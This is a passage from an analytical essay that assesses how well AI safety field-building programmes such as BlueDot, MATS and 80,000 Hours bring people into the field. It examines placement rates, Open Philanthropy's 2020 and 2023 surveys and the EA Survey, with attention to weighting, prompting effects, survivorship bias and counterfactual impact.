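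The cost per person also depends on which graduates are counted. At roughly £440 per student, the course cost about £150,000, or £1,200 for each graduate in the field and £7,500 for each of the 20. Even £7,500 would be cheap for an entire career in AI safety, if the 20 stay and do good work.

### Ten per cent of a thousand careers

In *AI safety fieldbuilding* (80,000 Hours, 2026), Aaron Gertler got his figure of nearly 100 careers by assuming a 10% effect on the nearly 1,000 BlueDot graduates in the field. The figure is a useful illustration, but it isn't evidence that the courses work, because he assumed the effect that someone would need to measure.

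The 10% is also ambiguous. If the courses raised each graduate's chance of joining by a tenth, say from 10% to 11%, then about 91 of 1,000 entrants joined because of a course. If the courses instead added ten percentage points to the chance of each of the 7,000 people they reached, then 700 people joined because of a course. Gertler clearly meant something like the lower figure, but a survey respondent who says that a course made them "10% more likely" to join could mean either.

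In an endnote, 80,000 Hours lists several complications, including graduates who will find jobs later, others who will leave the field, and work by volunteers and other people outside the staff. It still considers 100 a reasonable approximation.

The 2022 cohort is the closest thing to a check. Twenty out of 123 is 16%, which would give about 160 careers if it held for all 1,000 graduates. If only 11 of the 20 needed the course, which would still count as "most", the share is 9% and the total about 90. So 10% is a sensible guess if we trust BlueDot's reading of people's plans. But the 2022 cohort was unusual, with about 36% in the field two years later, compared with about 14% of everyone BlueDot has reached. Later students have had less time to find jobs, and they may differ in how much a course affects them.

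According to 80,000 Hours, only a few thousand people work on making advanced AI go well, so BlueDot, with 1,000 graduates in the field, may have taught a quarter of them or more. That share doesn't prove that the course influenced their career choices, because it would also be this high if people who had already decided to enter the field took the course as a standard introduction.

Gertler's broader conclusion was that each of BlueDot's seven staff has probably contributed more than they would have by working on AI safety directly. This requires an effect of only 0.7%, far below 10%, since that would bring in seven careers from 1,000 graduates. The calculation assumes that the extra entrants do work as valuable as the staff would have done, and it ignores the money and the volunteers. Even so, the case for running the courses is much stronger than the case for the estimate of 100 extra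 careers.

### Placement rates without a method

BlueDot's more recent figures are harder to assess than its 2022 analysis. It now advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months". Thomas-Walters complained that BlueDot doesn't define these roles or give a denominator or method. The figure is also hard to reconcile with Gertler's. If a quarter of graduates got full-time AI safety jobs within six months, we would expect far more than 1,000 out of 7,000 to have one by now. Either recent graduates get these jobs much more often than earlier ones did, or "impactful roles" include a lot of other work.

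Of the 17 programmes that Thomas-Walters examined, only two had published a response rate for the survey behind their results, and none had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part. Talos, a European policy fellowship, gave the numbers behind its placement rate (58 of 83 alumni), but only in an appeal for donations. LASR Labs, a research programme, stated in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security, but had published no report to support the figure. Placement rates can help an applicant choose a programme, but a very selective programme could have a high rate even if it taught people nothing.

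MATS, which publishes more than most programmes, reports that 46% of alumni answered its survey, and 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters took the second figure as a sign that many were motivated enough to enter the field without MATS. That worry seems reasonable, though someone who is eager to join a programme can still need its help to enter the field.

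Ryan Kidd replied that MATS mainly tries to get strong people into AI safety sooner, so it shouldn't be judged only on how many would never have entered the field without it. He cited results on publications, where 10% of alumni said that MATS had sped up their work by more than six months and 14% by one to six months. 78% of respondents, including some of those same people, said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. The 78% figure is very hard to interpret because it combines both answers, and "possibly" could mean a chance of 5% or 50%.

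The MATS alumni survey records separate answers on whether MATS sped up an outcome, improved it, or was necessary for anything similar to happen. One respondent gave all three answers for a single outcome, saying that MATS had sped it up by over six months, made it somewhat better and was possibly necessary for it to happen at all. These answers may honestly reflect what the respondent knew, but converting them into a fraction of a career would require more guesses.

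According to Kidd, Coefficient Giving has carried out several detailed investigations of MATS's impact but published none of them. If so, its grants may rest on better evidence than the public placement rates, but outsiders can't check that evidence.

### Removing jobs that never began

Placement records can also contain jobs that nobody took. High Impact Professionals, which helps experienced people move into more useful work across many causes, reported 36 high-impact career changes for 2024. In its summary of 2025, it reported more than 50 and explained that it had removed a small number of earlier career changes because they had not happened. These totals cover all of its causes, so they are only loosely relevant to AI safety.

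An organisation will record a career change that never happened only if it counts the change too early, for example when a person accepts an offer or announces that they are about to leave their job. It could avoid this by waiting until the person has been in the new job for a few months, but then its results would arrive even later. Counting early and correcting afterwards is a reasonable alternative if staff check old cases as carefully as they look for new ones. Otherwise the overcount will grow, because staff will add new successes without removing the changes that fell through.

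### The analysis that cut a marketing budget

An organisation can sometimes make a better decision without knowing its exact influence, as with 80,000 Hours' advertising. In an earlier post about growing its audience, 80,000 Hours called sponsored placements, especially on YouTube, its biggest source of growth, and said one sponsorship had brought in around 18,000 newsletter subscribers. Between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024, the number of subscribers doubled from 279,037 to 562,535.

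In 2024, 80,000 Hours spent about $3 million on marketing and its newsletter gained about 134,000 subscribers, which works out to $22 per new subscriber. The true cost was higher because some would have subscribed without any marketing. If one in 1,000 new subscribers goes on to a career in AI safety that they would otherwise have missed, the cost is about $22,000 per career, rising to about $440,000 if only one in 20,000 does.

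In the second quarter of 2025, 80,000 Hours staff analysed how cost-effectively $4.8 million of adverts and sponsorships had attracted promising users, and were disappointed by the results. The organisation then cut its marketing budget by about two-thirds and put more effort into videos and other content that could spread without paid adverts. It kept giving away books because the analysis had not changed its view of them.

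By late 2025 the newsletter was growing more slowly and the website had fewer visits, mainly because of the cut. 80,000 Hours was doing worse by audience size, though it may have been getting more for its money.

Staff at 80,000 Hours could reach this decision without knowing how many careers the adverts had changed. They only had to judge that the money would do more good elsewhere, which is much easier. But that judgement depends on who counts as promising, and 80,000 Hours didn't explain how it decided that or say whether it had followed any of these users into a job. If it mistook people who were already close to the field for the most promising ones, it may have cut adverts that were reaching people who had never heard of AI safety. Paid marketing was still part of its strategy in May 2026.

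## Surveys of people already working in the field

A funder can find people who already do valuable work and ask what led them to it, whereas course providers track where their students go. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) ran surveys of this kind in 2020 and 2023, and 80,000 Hours did well in both. But the respondents had already entered the field or seemed likely to, and Open Philanthropy funded many of the programmes they named.

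### Who received an invitation in 2020

Eli Rose and Claire Zabel, who worked on the funder's grants for building the effective altruism community, ran the first survey between September and November 2020. They wanted to know what had helped people into work that the funder considered a priority for the long-term future, such as reducing risks from AI, preventing pandemics and strengthening that community. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) sorts respondents by the work they seemed likely to do, with categories including technical AI work, AI policy and general policy. A large group had unclear plans, partly because many respondents were young. The results therefore describe people concerned with catastrophic risk in general, only some of whom worked on AI safety.

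The survey was by invitation only. Advisers in each field recommended people whose careers they expected to do a lot of good. As a rough test, an adviser had to be willing to spend at least a few hours a year helping the person, and to give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation rather than have the person leave the field for good. The survey was meant for people the advisers had first noticed, or come to think more highly of, since mid-2017. Participants also had to know effective altruism, or someone in it, well enough not to find such personal questions strange.

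Because of that last condition, a machine learning researcher who took up safety after reading a technical paper, and who never met anyone from effective altruism, would probably not have received an invitation. People who know the movement are also the most likely to have read 80,000 Hours. So the survey can't measure what share of the AI safety field the advice reached, only how its role compared with other influences on people close to the movement.

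Of the 242 people invited, 217 responded. That is a very high rate for a survey that took about three hours, though each respondent received $200. The people who didn't respond therefore can't have distorted the results much, but the way the funder chose the 242 could still have. The group was unusual in that 61% of respondents had studied at one of 15 top-ranked universities.

The survey also captured older influences than Rose and Zabel had intended. The median respondent first heard about effective altruism or related ideas in 2015, and Open Philanthropy estimated that people then took two to four years to come to its advisers' attention. Rose thought most of the effects in the survey happened between 2015 and 2018.

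### Weighting people by the value of their careers

Rose and Zabel reasoned that helping someone is worth more if that person's career will do more good. They therefore weighted each respondent by the expected value of their career, so one person with a weight of 100 counted as much as two with a weight of 50. One adviser proposed weights for all 217 people after looking at their career histories and plans. Other advisers gave their own figures where they disagreed, and the team averaged the results.

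Most people got a weight below 100, and a few got far more. Open Philanthropy emphasised that the weights were guesses and kept them secret. It gave the same weight to six people who worked for it or had close ties to it, to avoid ranking its own colleagues. People who had worked in the field for longer tended to get higher weights, since they'd had more time to do something impressive, so the weighting probably favours influences that were active earlier. Leaving out the roughly 30% of respondents with the lowest weights made little difference to the main results.

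The weights did greatly improve OpenAI's scores, because its employees tended to have high weights and to say that their employer had increased the good they expected to do. This mostly shows that people with important-looking jobs were glad to have them, and does not show that OpenAI drew people into AI safety.

### Four measures from one questionnaire

The survey began with open questions. It asked people to think of anything since their early teens that had increased the good they expected to do, compared with siblings, classmates or others with similar abilities and backgrounds. They could name a friend, a book, a hobby or an event. They then picked the four factors that had mattered most. After answering these questions, they saw a table of 34 organisations, written works and discussion platforms connected with effective altruism. They rated each one, then chose up to three that had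 helped them most.

Open Philanthropy turned the answers into four measures:

| Measure | What people responded to | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top factors | Open questions | An item's share of all listings, with four per person |
| Free-text mentions | The same open questions | The share of people who mentioned the item at all |
| Impact points | A table of 34 influences | Points for help, minus points for hindrance |
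| Top influences | The same table | An item's share of all listings, with up to three per person |

The team gave an influence 1 impact point for each person it had slightly helped, 3 for each person it had helped and 10 for each person it had helped a lot. They subtracted 1, 3 or 10 points in the same way for hindrance. Each respondent could choose "helped a lot" at most three times. Respondents could also tick several answers for one influence, in which case the team averaged the scores.

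Suppose Ines, the physics student from the earlier examples, fills in the table:

| Influence | Her answer | Points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Student group | Helped a lot | 10 |
| 80,000 Hours | Helped a lot, and slightly hindered | (10 − 1) ÷ 2 = 4.5 |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | Helped | 3 |
| An online forum | Hindered | −3 |
| The other 30 | No significant interaction | 0 |

Ines adds 4.5 points to the total for 80,000 Hours. If her weight is 50, she adds 225 weighted points, while someone with a weight of 10 who gives it full marks adds 100.

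The averaging rule sharply lowers the scores of mixed answers. Ines thinks that 80,000 Hours did her a lot of good and a little harm, which might suggest a score of 9, but mentioning the harm reduces the organisation's score from 10 to below 5. The scale is also arbitrary, as Open Philanthropy acknowledged. If the three degrees of help were worth 1, 2 and 3 points, influences that had helped many people slightly would score higher relative to those that had transformed a few careers.

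Ines might give a quite different impression in the open section. If her four top factors are her flatmate, her stubbornness, the student group and the summer fellowship, her answers add nothing to 80,000 Hours' score on that measure. They still count as a free-text mention if she brought it up anywhere while brainstorming.

### What the 217 respondents credited

Rose lists seven influences that did well on several measures: 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university groups, the Future of Humanity Institute (a research institute at Oxford), and the writings of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Singer. Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote early and widely read arguments about AI risk. Singer is a moral philosopher whose work on poverty and animals inspired much of effective altruism. OpenAI, LessWrong and the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on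 reasoning, did as well on some measures and worse on others.

This is good evidence that many people in the group believed 80,000 Hours had helped them, but we can learn little from it about advising calls in particular. The team counted both "Finding 80K online" and "80k Coaching" under 80,000 Hours. According to a footnote, when someone named coaching, the team gave half the credit to the organisation and half to the individual adviser, so two people who each named a call would add only one listing to the total for 80,000 Hours.

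Respondents made 867 listings of top factors, and Open Philanthropy found that about 62% fell outside the specific people, organisations, works and discussion platforms that it tracked. Some of that 62% still had a connection with effective altruism, such as conversations with people in the movement. But around half of all listings, such as a supportive family or an open-minded temperament, had no clear connection with it.

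Within the other 38%, organisations got about 40% of the credit, specific people 30%, written works 15%, and groups and forums 10%. The 30% for specific people amounts to about 12% of all listings. Several individuals who had given advice or made introductions scored as well as whole organisations. Some of the career advice that mattered most to respondents therefore probably came from friends and colleagues, who don't record it or report it to funders.

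Before the survey, Rose and Zabel thought a few efforts might be more than 100 times as influential as the others. The results were much more even, with the best influences earning about 40 times as many impact points as the worst, and none earning more than 10% of the total. This is compatible with 80,000 Hours' estimate that ten people accounted for most of the value of its plan changes, because the careers of the people an organisation helps can differ enormously in value.

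The design also made a ratio of 100 hard to reach. No respondent could give an influence more than 10 points, and the team had picked the 34 influences because it expected them to matter, so failed and obscure projects weren't on the list. The result also depends on how the team grouped the influences. All local groups shared one row, although the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone received between 40% and 55% of the groups' credit. None of the scores allow for cost, so a donor can't use the survey to see which influence achieved the most per dollar.

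### How the question changed the ranking

Local groups came first, or tied for first with 80,000 Hours, on the two measures based on open questions, but fourth and seventh on the two based on the table. Open Philanthropy's position changed far more, from 13th and 15th when people answered from memory to first and second when they saw its name.

A list can remind people of influences they might not think of while telling their life story, such as a small grant five years ago that allowed them to finish a degree. But Open Philanthropy suspected that a list may also lead people to answer the easier question of whether they like the organisation. Its own score was also problematic because respondents might have given it credit for funding other items in the table, and they knew it would see their answers with their names attached. It told readers that they should perhaps mostly ignore its ranking.

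80,000 Hours also did well in the open questions, which didn't prompt respondents with its name, so prompting can't fully explain its position. But these questions weren't entirely neutral, because respondents knew the survey was about effective altruism and related ideas.

Some respondents also contradicted themselves within a single questionnaire. Rose examined 50 respondents' answers in detail and found that about 20% had named an organisation, work or discussion platform as one of their four top factors but later ranked a different one above it. Ines would do this if she put the student group in her top four and left out 80,000 Hours, then ranked 80,000 Hours above the group when she saw the table. If the 50 were typical, the true rate is probably between 11% and 33%.

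Rose blamed this partly on the form's length and difficult questions, and recommended giving all four measures roughly equal weight. This prevents anyone from choosing the most favorable measure, but it can't correct errors that affect all four, such as a bias in who received an invitation.

The rankings also rest on small numbers, so a few different answers could change them. The Centre for Effective Altruism, the Center for Applied Rationality and the Future of Humanity Institute came third, fourth and fifth among unweighted top factors, although fewer than 16 people listed each of them. A commenter on Rose's introduction pointed out that the rating questions provide more statistical power than 217 respondents would suggest, because each person rated many influences. This makes comparisons between influences more precise, but the respondents may still be unrepresentative of the field.

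### The 329 people surveyed in 2023

The funder did not publish results from its second survey until 2026, in Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. The 329 respondents included employees of AI companies, staff at technical, policy and field-building organisations, and people early in their careers who seemed promising. As in 2020, the survey covered work on global catastrophic risks in general. In one question, respondents had to name the four influences that had mattered most to their current career path, without a list to choose from.

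In all, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. The table shows some of the individual results:

| Influence | People | Share of the 329 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Open Philanthropy | 14 | 4% |
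| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online course | 5 | 2% |

These are shares of people, whereas the 2020 top-factor measure gave shares of listings, which can be much lower for the same answers. If everyone in 2023 listed four influences, the 66 people (20%) who named 80,000 Hours supplied about 5% of the listings.

Groups and 80,000 Hours took the first two places in both surveys when people answered without a list. This agreement is reassuring because the surveys were three years apart, but the same funder ran both and recruited respondents from similar networks, so the results may well share the same biases.

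### Four influences and one career

The 66 people who named 80,000 Hours said that it was among the four most important influences on their path. They did not say that they would have stayed out of the field without it, and the other three influences might have been enough to bring them into it.

The influences in Bergal's full table add up to 426 listings from 329 people, even when we count each parent organisation only once. Treating every listing as a changed career would therefore give more changed careers than people, even before adding the partners, parents and personal qualities that respondents also listed. If one in ten of the 66 needed 80,000 Hours to enter the field, it brought in about seven of them. If half did, it brought in 33. The survey result fits both possibilities, and Neel Nanda's account shows that it can be hard to choose between such readings even for one person who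 has described his career in detail.

The 2020 survey asked people to compare themselves with their peers. While they were brainstorming, it told them not to worry yet about whether another event would have had a similar effect. Comparing people with their peers can give a very different answer from asking what would have happened without the event. For example, someone may do far more good than her brother because she found 80,000 Hours at 19, but she might have found it at 20 if she had missed it the first time. A later part of the questionnaire asked about such alternatives, but none of the four measures uses those answers.

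Survey respondents may also name things that influenced them in different ways. Adam Kaufman, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told Bergal that a student group at Harvard was probably necessary for him to seriously consider a career in AI safety. He thought that a conversation with Redwood's chief executive was probably decisive in getting him his current job, and that an internship there was necessary for him to take a full-time post. A survey would list all three equally, but the last two might only have determined where in the field he works.

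A survey question that asks only for the top four influences can also miss a necessary one. Ryan Kidd of MATS gave Bergal seven influences in order of importance. He ranked the parts of MATS that he took part in fifth and seventh, behind a student group, a workshop and two books, even though he said that its research phase "kicked off my career".

80,000 Hours repeats this result under the heading "Fieldbuilding works", writing that over 60% of several hundred people in the field cited a specific field-building project as one of the most important factors in their choice of path. Bergal's figure is 60%, and her respondents included people who were only likely to enter the field. These differences are small. A more serious problem is that 80,000 Hours offers the figure as evidence that AI safety would have grown much less without field-building. Showing that would require knowing how many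 of the 60% would have entered the field anyway.

### People the surveys could not reach

Both surveys suffer from survivorship bias, because their respondents had entered the field or seemed likely to. Rose called the 2020 results primarily data about success stories. People who tried to enter the field and gave up were largely missing, as were people who might have tried if approached differently.

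Suppose an advising service talks to 100 people, 30 of whom would have entered AI safety without it. The calls put off 10 of those 30 but win over 15 of the others, so 35 people enter the field, five more than would have without the service. A survey of people in the field would include those 35, 15 of whom could truthfully say they needed the service, but would miss the 10 who were put off.

In the 2020 survey, hindrance accounted for less than 10% of the impact points for all but a few influences. This is not very reassuring, because anyone whom an influence had driven away completely was not there to report it. The survey could still pick up people who had been annoyed but stayed. Respondents gave more negative answers about organisations and writing linked to the rationalist community, a movement devoted to clearer thinking that overlaps with effective altruism, although some of these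 scored highly overall.

A survey that covers only people who entered the field also cannot show how often a programme succeeds. If 66 people in the field credit 80,000 Hours, it may have reached a few hundred people like them or many thousands.

### A funder asking about its grantees

The way respondents were recruited could have raised the 2023 figures considerably. Bergal says her team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through field-building organisations. As a hypothetical example, suppose 79 of the 329 respondents came through these organisations and 36 of them (46%) named 80,000 Hours, while 30 of the other 250 (12%) named it. The total would be 66 people, or 20%, the same as in the survey. But if most of the field resembles those 250, a better estimate for the field would be close to 12%.

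The 2020 survey had a similar problem. Some of the advisers who recommended respondents worked at organisations in the table. Leaders of several of those organisations, including 80,000 Hours, gave feedback on the design, although they had an interest in the results. Their knowledge probably helped, since respondents named no widely important influence from effective altruism in the open questions that the table had missed.

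Respondents also had an interest in how they answered, because the survey came from the largest philanthropic funder in their field, and some of them probably worked for its grantees or hoped for grants. Few would have lied, but someone choosing a fourth influence might more easily think of a programme the funder supports than of a school friend. Bergal warns that this may have happened. Her team tries to correct for some of these effects when it uses the data, but the published percentages are uncorrected.

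The 60% also depends on how widely the team gives. If one funder supported every student group, course and conference, nearly everyone in the field would have used something that funder paid for, and many would name it whether or not it had made a difference. It would be more useful for a grantmaker to compare the careers of people at universities with a funded group with those of people at similar universities without one.

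Open Philanthropy did have good reason to want honest answers, since it would waste its own money if it misjudged its grantees. In its 2020 questionnaire, it urged people to give criticism even if it was based only on a gut feeling. It withheld the scores of the less successful organisations because it thought publishing them might make those organisations look worse than the evidence justified. That was considerate, but it means outsiders can't check the full ranking.

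### What has changed since 2022

The 2023 survey mainly captured effects from 2020 to 2022. In those years MATS was new and few people had finished an online AI safety course, which helps to explain why only six people named MATS and five named a course. Bergal advises against treating the table as current. She also thinks that many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism before 2023, and that encountering it directly is now more common. If so, groups and articles about effective altruism probably matter less than they did, and courses and videos about AI probably matter more.

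Nobody seems to have published a newer survey that asks people in AI safety the same questions. The closest is 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), which reports what 38 people running organisations in the field look for when they hire. When asked how applicants could best build their skills, they mentioned several programmes more than once, with BlueDot's courses first, followed by the Talos Fellowship and MATS. Employers can judge well whether a course has prepared someone for a job, but they usually know much less about why that person wanted to work in AI safety. So these answers don't show that BlueDot and MATS have overtaken 80,000 Hours as influences on career choice.

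### What readers of the 2023 results objected to

Commenters on LessWrong mostly argued about whether the career changes were worthwhile, and paid little attention to how the survey had measured them. One thought that perhaps half of the people who took up AI safety in the following year would never catch up with AI systems in research ability, and so favoured putting less effort into programmes for beginners. Another asked whether the prospect of very capable AI arriving soon was a reason to choose direct work over field-building. Bergal replied that people, including some university students, often do useful work within a year of getting involved. She accepted that short timelines counted somewhat against programmes for high school students.

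Respondents to the 2020 survey typically took two to four years from first hearing about the ideas to impressing the funder's advisers, which suggests a slower path than in Bergal's examples. The two periods start and end at different points, and someone can do useful work long before an adviser hears of it. But a funder that expects very capable AI within a few years should probably not assume that most newcomers will be as quick as the people Bergal describes.

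Another commenter asked why someone with ten years' experience feeding the homeless should move into AI safety, and said they had met dozens of people who seemed to be under pressure to make such a change. Others replied that the field also needs managers, recruiters and communicators, and one said they knew two doctors from public health who now do exceptional work on AI risk. The surveys can't settle this disagreement. The 2020 questions about overall impact let respondents consider what they had given up, but nobody asked them to estimate it, and people who regretted the move and left would not have been in the sample.

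Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that some field-building is predictably very good for the world and some is predictably very bad. His rough test is whether a programme mostly sends people to places that reward building more powerful AI, or to positions where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening. Bergal acknowledges that field-building can do harm, such as by misrepresenting ideas or giving influence to people who misuse it, but her best guess is that the benefits so far have been substantially larger. The survey percentages don't help resolve this disagreement, because an engineer at an AI company who names 80,000 Hours counts as much towards its 20% as a government adviser who does.

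## Surveys of the wider community and of advice users

Coefficient Giving surveyed a few hundred people it had picked for their work or promise. Two other surveys were open to far more people, one to anybody who identifies with effective altruism and the other to people who use 80,000 Hours. The percentages for 80,000 Hours were much higher in both than the 20% among Coefficient Giving's respondents in 2023, but neither survey included a question about what had led people to AI safety.

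### Who ticked 80,000 Hours in the 2024 EA Survey

The research organisation Rethink Priorities runs the EA Survey every year or two. The survey had 2,078 respondents in 2024, down from more than 3,500 in 2022. According to a comment by David Moss of Rethink Priorities on *Announcing EA Survey 2022* (2022), the usual invitation addresses people who think of themselves, even loosely, as effective altruists, and encourages newcomers to answer. An engineer who works on AI safety but has no interest in effective altruism would probably ignore the invitation.

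In one question, respondents ticked which factors on a list had been important for getting involved in effective altruism. They could tick any number, and those who ticked at least one chose 3.7 on average. 80,000 Hours was the most common choice (59%), followed by personal contact with effective altruists (45%), the charity evaluator GiveWell (34%) and effective altruism groups (31%). Someone who ticked an item because they liked a few articles counts as much as someone who changed career after a call.

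80,000 Hours also helped to recruit the respondents. About 18.5% of them reached the survey through it. When Rethink Priorities excluded these people, the share who ticked 80,000 Hours fell from 59% to 53%, though it still came first. That implies that roughly 85% of the excluded respondents had ticked it. The 53% isn't clearly the better figure, because people who follow 80,000 Hours closely are part of the community too, and some of them would have found the survey another way. Nobody knows the true make-up of the community, so the sample can't be weighted to match it.

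A second question asked what, in the last 12 months, had had the largest positive influence on the respondent's ability to have an impact. Thirty-four percent chose at least one of 80,000 Hours' services, and 42% chose personal contact. The 34% figure also leaves out people who chose nothing on the list. In 2022, when people could choose at most three items, 31% chose 80,000 Hours. The increase probably means very little, since people chose more items on average once Rethink Priorities removed the limit.

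Advising calls make up a small part of the 34%. They received 1.8% of all choices, and respondents made 2.7 choices on average, so about 5% of respondents chose them. The website, the podcast and the job board were each chosen more often. Most respondents presumably didn't have a call that year, so the low share doesn't mean that calls are ineffective. If 10% did, about half of them rated the call among their largest influences, which would be impressive. Rethink Priorities did not report how many respondents had a call.

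### Newcomers and committed members

In 2014 and 2015, about 20% of respondents said 80,000 Hours was important for getting involved. The figure had risen to 58% by 2022 and has changed little since. The wording and the list of options changed during this period, but no other option's share grew nearly as much.

Comparing people by the year they joined gives a similar result. Recent joiners gave about 15% of their ticks to 80,000 Hours, while the earliest joiners gave it about 10%. Among the newest members, 25% first heard of effective altruism from 80,000 Hours, compared with 16% of all respondents.

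People leaving could explain part of this pattern. Suppose that 25 of every 100 newcomers arrive through 80,000 Hours every year, and that half of those 25 drop out within five years, but only a quarter of the other 75 do. After five years, about 18% of the people who remain will have come through 80,000 Hours. A survey would then show that 80,000 Hours brought in a larger share of newer members than of older ones, even though recruitment had not changed. In *EA Survey 2022*, Sleegers and Moss give the same warning about comparing people who joined at different times.

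They also looked at how people had found 80,000 Hours. The largest group had searched online for something like "ethical careers". Far fewer mentioned adverts, although some of the searches may have led to paid results. Someone who searches for that already wants a career that does good, so 80,000 Hours can't take much credit for the wish, but it may deserve more credit for steering them towards AI safety. Without it, the same person might have landed on a page about charity jobs or renewable energy and not heard about AI safety for years.

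Rethink Priorities also compared people who called themselves highly or considerably engaged in effective altruism with everyone else:

| Share choosing each item in 2024 | More engaged | Less engaged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80,000 Hours, for getting involved | 62% | 56% |
| Personal contact, for getting involved | 61% | 27% |
| 80,000 Hours, for recent ability to have an impact | 32% | 37% |
| Personal contact, for recent ability to have an impact | 61% | 18% |
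| 80,000 Hours calls alone, for recent ability to have an impact | 7% | 3% |

80,000 Hours matters to both groups, and the big difference between them is in personal contact. It makes sense that a website helps people on the edge of a community more than those who can ask a colleague. Ethnic differences fit this explanation. Respondents who weren't white were more likely than white respondents to credit 80,000 Hours with their recent ability to have an impact (42% against 32%) and less likely to credit personal contact (36% against 45%).

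The figure for calls is partly circular, though. The survey's examples of "considerable engagement" include applying for career coaching, so people who have had a call are more likely to be in the more engaged group, whatever the call did for them. When a commenter raised a similar worry about conferences, Moss replied that attending something is different from finding it important, and that many highly engaged people had never been to a conference. That is a reasonable defence of the broad pattern, but a weaker defence of a gap as small as that between 7% and 3%.

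### From effective altruism to AI safety

Getting involved in effective altruism often means giving money to charity. In the 2024 survey, 27% of respondents said that donating was their main way of doing good, while 29% worked full time on a cause they considered impactful. Pedersen and Moss report in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* that, of about 1,850 people, 35% called AI risks a top priority and 30% called global health and poverty one. If 35% of the full-time workers worked on AI, they would make up about 10% of the sample. The true share could well be higher, because more engaged people give AI a higher priority. Even so, most of the people in the 59% don't have AI safety careers.

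Rethink Priorities broke down its results on influences by gender, ethnicity and engagement, but not by cause, so they don't show how the people who put AI first came to the movement. The closest available comparison is from the 2022 survey, in which 28.6% of people who had first heard of effective altruism from 80,000 Hours gave global poverty the highest rating, compared with 28.7% of all respondents. Coming to the movement through 80,000 Hours therefore didn't mean being interested only in AI at that time.

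Many people seem to have come to AI safety by first joining the movement for its general ideas and later changing their minds about causes. About 60% of the respondents who prioritised the long-term future, a group that overlaps heavily with those worried about AI, had previously put another cause first. In another edition of the *EA Survey*, 57% thought they would probably or definitely have got involved even if the community had not been working on the causes that interested them most at the time, while 32% thought it more likely that they would not have. On this path, an article about malaria could be the first step towards a job in AI safety. But it would be only the first of several influences, and the later ones might have had the same effect on someone who had joined through a friend.

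The two-step path may be getting less common, as Bergal believes, and a few figures provide weak evidence for this. Undergraduates made up 18% of EA Survey respondents in 2020 and 9% in 2024, though the survey's sample changes from year to year. According to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, MATS received 1,184 completed applications for its sixth cohort and 2,210 for its tenth, in summer 2026. However, applications fell to 878 in between, and many of the applicants may still be effective altruists.

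80,000 Hours' shift towards AI in 2025 should have a similar effect. One of its staff guessed that the shift would bring somewhat fewer people into effective altruism, partly because 80,000 Hours might sometimes link to the AI safety community instead of the effective altruism movement. Someone who watches its video about AI risk, takes a course and joins a research team may never think of themselves as an effective altruist. The EA Survey would miss that person, but would still count a donor who read the career guide in 2016 and now gives to malaria charities. The 59% could therefore be too high or too low as a guide to 80,000 Hours' part in AI safety careers.

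### What 80,000 Hours' own users answered

In its 2022 user survey, 80,000 Hours asked people which resources connected with effective altruism had influenced their careers and which had influenced them most. Sixty-one percent chose 80,000 Hours as the most influential and 7% chose the Centre for Effective Altruism, though 59% selected the Centre when asked what else had influenced them.

This distinction changes the ranking of the Centre's programmes. More people called its online forum influential (64%) than its EA Global conferences (44%), but when asked which programme had influenced them most, 48% chose the conferences and 25% the forum. Those percentages come from small samples, so the exact numbers are unreliable. The reversal is still plausible, since far more people can read a forum than attend a conference, and a weekend of conversations probably changes more plans than a few posts.

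80,000 Hours advertised the survey three times in its newsletter, twice on its podcast and in a banner on its website. It also bought social media adverts and posted in online groups. Then it emailed everyone it had advised, people whose career plan changes it had already recorded, and people who had told staff that 80,000 Hours had helped them get a particular job. Team leaders wrote personally to people their programmes had affected.

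This was a sensible way to find people whose careers had changed, which was one purpose of the survey. But it is a poor way to estimate the share of users the advice influenced, because the people the advice had helped most were the easiest to reach and had the most reason to reply. For example, if 28% of all users consider 80,000 Hours the biggest influence on their career, and they are four times as likely as other users to fill in the survey, 61% of respondents will name 80,000 Hours.

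The emails also went to some applicants whom 80,000 Hours had turned down for advice, and to people who had given feedback, including negative feedback. That would have brought in a few users who were less satisfied, but people who entered AI safety without using 80,000 Hours had no reason to take the survey.

Not all the respondents were heading for AI safety. Just under 60% counted AI safety and policy among the most pressing problems, but respondents could choose several, and nearly half chose climate change. Most had already heard of effective altruism when they came across 80,000 Hours, so it can't have introduced them to the movement, though it may have shaped what they did next.

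### Four percentages side by side

The 20% in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* is much lower than these results, but the questions were so different that matching numbers would be surprising.

| Result for 80,000 Hours | Who answered | What the question asked | Answers allowed | Options listed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 61% | Its own users, 2022 | Which resource connected with effective altruism had most influenced their career | Apparently one | Apparently |
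| 59% | People who identify with effective altruism, 2024 | What had been important for getting involved in the movement | Any number | Yes |
| 34% | The same survey, 2024 | What had most increased their ability to have an impact in the last 12 months | Any number | Yes |
| 20% | 329 people doing, or likely to do, work on catastrophic risks, 2023 | What had mattered most to their current career path | Four | No |

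A single group of people could produce all four percentages. In a hypothetical group of 100 people in the movement, 80,000 Hours helped 59 to get involved, and 34 benefited from its job board, podcast or other services in the past year. Only 20 name it when asked to list four influences on their careers from memory, a list that can also include parents, partners and personal qualities. 80,000 Hours then surveys its newsletter subscribers, and 33 of the 100 respond, including all 20 who named it. If those 20 call it the most influential resource of its kind, they make up 61% of the responses.

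The respondents were in fact different people, so the percentages could differ even more. The time period also matters. Someone who found effective altruism through the career guide in 2016 and now works at an AI safety organisation would tick 80,000 Hours for getting involved, but might well not tick it for the last 12 months, when a manager and a few colleagues probably did more for their work.

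The 20% figure is the best starting point of the four for a funder interested in AI safety, because it comes from asking the most relevant people the hardest question, though it also includes work on other catastrophic risks.

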